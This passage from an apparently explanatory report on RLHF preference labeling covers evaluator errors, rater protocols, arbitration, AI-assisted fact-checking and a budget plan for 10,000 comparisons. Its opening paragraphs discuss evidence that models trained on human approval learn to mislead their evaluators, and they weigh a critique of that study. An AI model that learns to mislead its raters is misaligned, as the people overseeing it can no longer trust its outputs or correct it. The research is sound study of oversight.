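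In the programming task, the software had cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics didn't repeat the training for this task, or for the reading task with the other reward model. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would misjudge the outputs of the corrected model. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings, but they doubt that this study shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

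Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, published on LessWrong in December 2025. They argued that many companies may also have to shorten their training texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The comparison with hurried readers is reasonable, since their own evaluators had no time to read the passages. The argument about shortened texts is weaker, because a developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would normally fix the problem before training.

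The critique doesn't change the error rates measured before RLHF, because the flaws were in the later training. People with short time limits misjudged 41–43% of the reading outputs and 31% of the programs. The same people made more mistakes on the outputs produced after RLHF, but the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF causes an increase this large, at least for reading. The programming result is less affected because most of the problem descriptions were complete, though it still needs a new test without the cuts.

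### What evaluators believe about the AI

Evaluators who see everything that happened may still choose according to what they expect the AI to do next. Suppose a self-driving car takes a short road along a cliff in one video and a longer, safer road in another. An evaluator who thinks the car is an excellent driver may prefer the cliff road because it is faster, while one who expects it to make mistakes may prefer the longer road, even though the car drove perfectly in both videos.

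*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. The car drove legally in both videos of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

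People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving, but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video.

The evidence is also fairly weak. Each group had only 46 people after the researchers excluded many participants who failed attention checks, and the researchers analysed only the choices people made with extreme confidence. The crash video may also have made people think about safety in general without changing their opinion of this car, although comments people wrote after the videos suggest that those who saw the crash thought less of the car's abilities.

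Which belief produces the best labels depends on how well the AI will perform after training. In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid with a dangerous cliff. The simulated evaluator assumed that the agent would make random moves at a certain rate. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.9 if the evaluator expected none and 3.5 if the evaluator expected half its moves to be random. When half its moves were random, it did better with the evaluator who expected this (−7.4 compared with −8.5). However, an agent with 10% random moves did best with an evaluator who expected none.

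With written answers, evaluators' beliefs about a model might affect their ratings mostly by changing how carefully they check its work. An evaluator who trusts a model's arithmetic may not recalculate a total, and one who has just caught it in a mistake may check every figure in the next answer. Dandekar and colleagues didn't test this, but a company could by telling evaluators different things about the same model's reliability and then counting how many planted errors they catch.

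## Rater protocols and how well each is supported

A rater protocol sets the rules for collecting judgements, including who sees which items, in what order and with what help, and how many people judge each item. Most of the measures below target one kind of error and do little about the others. In the table, "tested" means that researchers tried the measure itself, and "error measured" means that they showed the problem exists but not that the measure works.

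| Measure | Error it targets | Best support |
|---|---|---|
| Display checks | Faults the screen hides | Tested on other labeling (video ratings) |
| Balanced sides | Habitual choice of one side | Error measured in other labeling (search pages) |
| Random order | Influence of earlier items | Error measured in other labeling |
| Judging compared systems at the same time | Drift with hour and day | Error measured in other labeling |
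| Self-paced sessions with free breaks | Fatigue | Inferred from radiology |
| Gold items with a chosen share of faults | Missed rare faults | Tested on other labeling (blood cells) |
| Hidden repeats | Unstable preferences | Tested on preference data, as a diagnosis only |
| An "unsure" answer | Choices with no preference behind them | Inferred from opinion surveys |
| Separate questions for separate qualities | Different readings of "better" | Tested on other labeling, with mixed results |
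| Prompts to read to the end | Skipped passages | Untested, but preference data show the skipping |
| A second evaluator, with arbitration | One person's slips | Inferred from radiology |
| Evidence gathered by AI | Too little time or knowledge | Tested on other labeling (fact-checking AI answers) |

### Screens, sides and timing

For images and video, the online screen tests described earlier take a worker a few minutes and brought ratings somewhat closer to laboratory ratings. English breast screening centres check their displays and room lighting every month, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. A home worker can pass the test in a dark room and then move to a sunny spot, so a labeling company would need to repeat it more often, perhaps at the start of each session. For text, the company probably only needs to require a window wide enough to show both answers side by side.

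Assigning sides at random costs nothing but, as noted earlier, corrects only the average and not the individual labels. A company could also show every pair twice with the sides swapped, which doubles the cost, or it could add a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(left over right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_left − r_right + b)))

Here b is the advantage of being on the left. If b is 0.13, the left answer wins 53% of the time when the two are equally good. Because the sides are assigned at random, fitting the model can separate b from the quality of the answers. Using a single b means assuming that every rater has the same side bias, but at Bing the untrained judges favoured the left page far more than the experienced ones did.

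The order of items matters because people compare each one with what they saw before. At Bing, judges who graded the first page of a session "perfect" gave that grade to later pages 47% more often than usual. A first grade of "bad" made later "bad" grades 9% more common. Thomas and colleagues recommend mixing the queries within a session so that consecutive pages are clearly different and judges rely less on the previous one. Preference labels should be less affected, since raters compare each answer with another on the same screen.

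Releasing all the compared systems for judging at once protects against changes in the judges' standards. Bing's scores varied with the hour, and also by about two points over the week. American judges were more generous at weekends, and Spanish judges were harsh on Mondays. The two answers in a comparison are judged at the same hour and on the same day, so the main risk for preference data is in comparing this month's results with last month's. Judging some of last month's pairs again would reveal a shift. Thomas and colleagues didn't test whether the measures they recommend remove the errors.

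The best guide to session length is still mammography. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no clear drop in cancer detection as readers worked through 200 women's mammograms, choosing their own pace and breaks. A company can give its evaluators the same freedom at little cost, but not if it also sets a quota that penalizes them for taking breaks.

### Gold items, repeats and better questions

In the blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues, balanced gold items reduced misses but increased false alarms, and they took up a third of the participants' work. For preference labels, a company can make a gold pair by planting a mistake in a copy of a good answer. This tests only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. It also works badly for taste, because a gold item about humour would mainly show whether the evaluator shares the company's sense of humour.

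Hidden repeats measure how stable a rater's choice is, but don't make it more stable. Ghafouri and colleagues propose several versions, such as repeating an item weeks later, which can reveal that the rater had no real opinion, and rewording it, which can reveal a preference that depends on the wording. They would leave out, or give less weight to, ratings that vary wildly where there is little to prefer, such as ratings of a greeting. They regard choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that may still be worth training on.

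Before removing a rater who fails these checks, a company should compare their repeat judgments of clear pairs with those of close pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues also cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. For comparisons, separate buttons for "about equally good" and "I can't judge this" would be more useful. Training can treat the first response as a tie, and the company can send pairs that get the second to someone who knows the subject. Evaluators might press either button to avoid work, but then they would also press it on gold pairs with an obvious answer. Neither button helps when an evaluator is confident but wrong.

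Asking about accuracy, tone and safety separately takes longer, but it stops raters from mixing factual errors with matters of taste in one label. A related approach divides the task itself. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI model split questions into parts, answer the parts where its confidence was high, leave the rest to people and combine the results into a final answer. This raised accuracy over people working alone by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts.

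Splitting the task made no difference when people had to detect deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered the conversation's topic and not whether the AI was being deceptive. Separate scores for accuracy and tone could fail similarly if every sentence of an answer is true but the whole is misleading, so it makes sense to also keep an overall question. The gains are also uncertain, because each rests on about 30 questions or fewer.

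Nobody seems to have tested whether comprehension questions about the end of each answer improve preference labels. A cheaper option is to place some of the planted mistakes in the final paragraphs of gold pairs. This measures how many evaluators miss the mistakes, and it also gives evaluators a reason to keep reading if they know about such items.

### Double reading and arbitration

Adding a second evaluator is the most expensive of the common measures, and its effect depends on what happens when the two disagree. In English breast screening, a third reader or a group settles the disagreement. Of the 46 centres in the large trial of reading order, 13 used a single third reader and 33 used a group of two or more.

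Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, and every reader catches 80% of the cancers and recalls about 3% of the healthy women. If the readers' errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80 | 20 | 320 |
| Recall if either reader says so | 96 | 4 | 630 |
| Recall only if both say so | 64 | 36 | 10 |
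| A third reader settles disagreements | 90 | 10 | 30 |

Recalling a woman when either reader recommends it removes most of the misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both readers to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Arbitration produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single reader, but it requires 10,000 second readings and about 650 third readings.

Real readers' errors are far from independent. In the trial, the two readers disagreed about 3.5% of the women, and the centres recalled 4.2% in the end. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that 60% of the cases a reader wanted to recall led to further tests. If this counts recalls by either reader, at least one reader voted to recall about 6.9% of the women, and both voted to recall 3.5%. On that assumption, arbitration led to the recall of only about a fifth of the disputed women.

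Screening found cancer in 0.9% of the women, so both readers must have wanted to recall at least 2.6% who turned out not to have it. If the readers' errors had been independent, they would both have made this mistake for about 0.2% of the women. Some healthy tissue probably looks suspicious to almost everyone. In 30 of the centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision and may sometimes have followed it.

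Reversing the second reader's order did not increase disagreements or cancer detection, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had expected it to increase both. The result was the same in the 16 centres where the software hid the first reader's decision, with cancer found in 0.88% of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group.

The most likely explanation is that readers didn't miss more cancers towards the end of these short batches, so the reversal had nothing to correct. Readers departed from the plan for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which would have slightly weakened any benefit. Some found the reversed order awkward because they had to reverse the paperwork too.

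Both groups in the trial had two readers, so it doesn't show that the second reader is useless. It also didn't randomly assign centres to use a single arbitrator or a group, so it can't show which is better. A group can pool what its members noticed, but one confident person may sway the others. In the experiment with AI safety proposals described earlier, discussion alone didn't bring researchers closer to the judgements of those outside the discussion.

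The right way to handle a disagreement over preference labels depends on its cause. If two evaluators disagree about whether a program deletes files, someone should run it. If one prefers the funny poem and the other the tender one, a third opinion won't settle it. Keeping both labels is better, since it correctly trains the reward model to give the two poems similar scores.

### Which pairs deserve a second opinion

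Suppose each evaluator is right about a pair with probability p, errors are independent, and a third evaluator settles disagreements. Accuracy then rises by

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

and each pair needs an average of 1 + 2p(1 − p) extra judgements. Dividing the second number by the first gives the price of correcting one label:

| One evaluator's accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Extra judgements per corrected label |
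|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | No number is enough |
| 65% | 6.8 points | 21 |
| 80% | 9.6 points | 14 |
| 95% | 4.3 points | 26 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 105 |

A second opinion is most useful on pairs that are fairly close but where people still do clearly better than chance. The second evaluator nearly always confirms the first on very easy pairs, and extra votes on pairs that nobody can tell apart are just more guesses.

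Suppose evaluators are 99% accurate on 8,000 easy pairs and 80% accurate on 2,000 harder ones. Giving every pair a second judgement, and a third where needed, takes about 10,800 extra judgements and corrects 270 labels. Doing this only for the harder pairs takes 2,640 and corrects 192. That is 71% of the benefit for about a quarter of the extra judgements, provided that the harder pairs can be identified. Two clues that a pair is hard are an evaluator's report that one answer was only "slightly better" and a small gap between the reward model's scores.

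High-stakes pairs are worth rating more than once, even when they are easy. If a wrong label on a medical question does ten times as much harm as a wrong label on a poem, using 26 extra judgements to correct the medical label prevents more harm per judgement than using 14 to correct the poem's.

All of these figures assume independent errors. The majority-vote calculation showed that adding people who share a mistake doesn't remove it, so it helps if the second evaluator has different knowledge from the first and can't see the first one's choice.

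### When the assistant is persuasive and wrong

An AI model can also assist raters by suggesting an answer, criticising one or finding evidence. But it adds errors of its own, and raters may accept them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

In August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues published a study in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest-imaging cases with suggestions from a language model. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given radiologists' descriptions. GPT-4o, given the images without those descriptions, was right in 27%.

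When the model's rationale was better, readers' odds of rejecting a correct suggestion were 21% lower, but their odds of accepting a wrong one were 71% higher. In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking growth on the lining of the lung for a different tumour. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five were right after seeing the model's correct suggestion.

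Suppose readers would otherwise reject 40% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones. Given the reported effects, a better rationale would lead them to reject about 34% of correct suggestions and accept 53% of wrong ones. If readers who reject a wrong suggestion always find the right diagnosis, the better rationale improves overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 71% of the time.

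Greater expertise went with 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, which would reduce a 40% chance of accepting one to about 26%. Greater confidence also went with lower odds, but the difference was smaller. The study had only ten readers, so its estimates of how large these effects are in general are imprecise.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found stronger support for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The gains from a diagnosis with little or no explanation (5 points) and from a list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) could both be due to chance.

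Part of the advantage of step-by-step explanations may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only its first choice. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage, although another analysis that allowed for the model's errors still favoured them.

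When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30% of the time and the bare diagnosis 31% of the time, so the explanation neither made wrong advice more persuasive nor helped them catch the error. When the first item on the list was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. These percentages come from very few cases, since the step-by-step version was wrong in only four.

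Explanations helped people catch an AI's errors on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's answer correctly answered 27.5% of the questions it got wrong, and those who also saw its explanation correctly answered 47.5%. The group with explanations also agreed with the AI's correct answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%). That group's overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

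The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step with the text. With a chest scan, the reader has to decide whether the sign the model describes is really there and what it means. If this is right, an evaluator should benefit from a note that line 14 of a program deletes a folder, which is easy to check. A fluent assurance that a treatment is standard practice could do more harm than good, unless it comes with a source.

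It is also hard to predict who will benefit from AI assistance. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much the AI helped or harmed them. By contrast, AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* describes a 2026 study of brain scans in which gains shrank as experience grew. Experts got better answers from the model because they wrote better descriptions for it, but they needed its help less.

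These findings are compatible, because experience could protect people from bad advice in one task and leave them little to gain from advice in another. To decide who gets AI help, a company can give each person some items with help and some without and compare the results, but it shouldn't rely on their CVs.

### AI help for judging AI answers

The closest evidence to preference labeling comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, collected 1,918 sentences from answers by its Gemini models and asked whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of them, while a majority vote of online workers was right about 80.6%. (The standard of truth was the judgement of more careful human raters.)

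The workers were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

Jain and colleagues then gave workers ten different forms of AI help. Workers who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped workers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When workers had that help on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that they judged roughly 85% of those sentences correctly.

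As workers became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A company that tests an assistant on new evaluators and then keeps using it for a year could end up with worse labels than it would get without the assistant.

The same approach worked less well on the broader set of tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, which included hard science questions and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini judged 68.9% of the items correctly, and the majority vote of online workers was correct on 49.9%. Dividing the items between them by confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the workers right on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect division would have reached only about 78%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to show where people could help.

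Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right but by only 5.3 points where they were wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People with this help scored slightly higher than the AI alone (37.7%), but the difference amounts to less than one of the 122 test items.

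Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which an AI critic was better at finding flaws than individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. They also cite research in which people relied less blindly on AI when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its advice. For preference labels, this evidence favours recording the evaluator's own choice first, then showing sources and quotations without a verdict. Keeping both this choice and the one made afterwards shows whether the help changed the evaluator's decision.

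### A protocol for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a company can pay 20 evaluators for 10,000 comparisons in total, or 500 each. Every repeat, gold pair or second opinion then takes the place of a new pair. A reasonable division would be:

| Use | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| New pairs, judged once | 8,000 |
| Gold pairs | 600 |
| Hidden repeats by the same person | 400 |
| Second judgements of random pairs | 300 |
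| Second judgements of high-stakes or fairly close pairs | 500 |
| Third judgements to settle disagreements | 200 |

Giving up a fifth of the new pairs increases the random error in the results by about 12%. Giving every pair a second judgement, and a third when the first two disagree, would leave money for fewer than 5,000 pairs.

Each evaluator first receives 20 gold pairs spread over the whole job, using 400 of the 600 gold pairs in total. In 200 of those 400, one answer contains a serious planted mistake, early in the text in 100 pairs and near the end in the other 100. Someone who guesses has a 98% chance of getting fewer than 15 of the 20 right, compared with 1% for someone who is 90% accurate. The remaining 200 gold pairs are for testing up to five evaluators with doubtful results on 40 more each, so that nobody loses work over a short unlucky run.

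The 400 repeats come at least a few days after the first judgement, with the sides swapped in half of them. The 300 random second judgements measure ordinary agreement to within about 5 percentage points. The company can't use the other 500 for this, because it chose those pairs for being difficult or important. If evaluators disagree on 40% of the 500, there are exactly enough third judgements to settle all 200 disputes. If a specialist costs five times as much as an ordinary evaluator, the same money settles only 40 disputes, and those about facts or safety should come first.

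For every comparison, the software should record the evaluator's code, which side each answer appeared on, the local time, the time spent, the screen size, the version of the instructions and any AI help shown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that analysts of preference data usually lack records of breaks, workload and earlier distressing material. The company should keep those records too, since it can't reconstruct them later.

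It should also decide in advance which results would lead to a change:

| Result | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The left answer wins more than 51.5% of new pairs | A habit of choosing one side | Add the term for position to the reward model |
| Evaluators notice late mistakes at least 15 points less often than early ones | Skipped endings | Ask about the last part and relax any quota |
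| An evaluator gets fewer than 15 of 20 gold pairs right | Guessing or missing knowledge | Give 40 more, then train or reassign the person if needed |
| People repeat their own choices about as often as they agree with others | Weak preferences | Allow ties and don't look for differences in values |
| People repeat their own choices at least 10 points more often than they agree with others | Different values or readings of the question | Find out which, and rewrite the question if it is unclear |
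| Agreement falls by more than 10 points between the first and second half of the job | Drifting standards or harder pairs | Have people judge some early pairs again |

These thresholds are roughly the smallest differences that samples of this size can distinguish from chance. They were calculated as if judgements were independent, so the real margins are somewhat wider. A result just past a threshold is therefore a reason to collect more data before making an expensive change. Nobody has tested this protocol as a whole.

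If the company also shows evaluators evidence gathered by AI, it should withhold that evidence for a random half of the first 400 gold pairs. This comparison could detect a difference in accuracy of about 8 points. The company should repeat it as evaluators gain practice, and stop showing the evidence if they become less accurate with it than without it.
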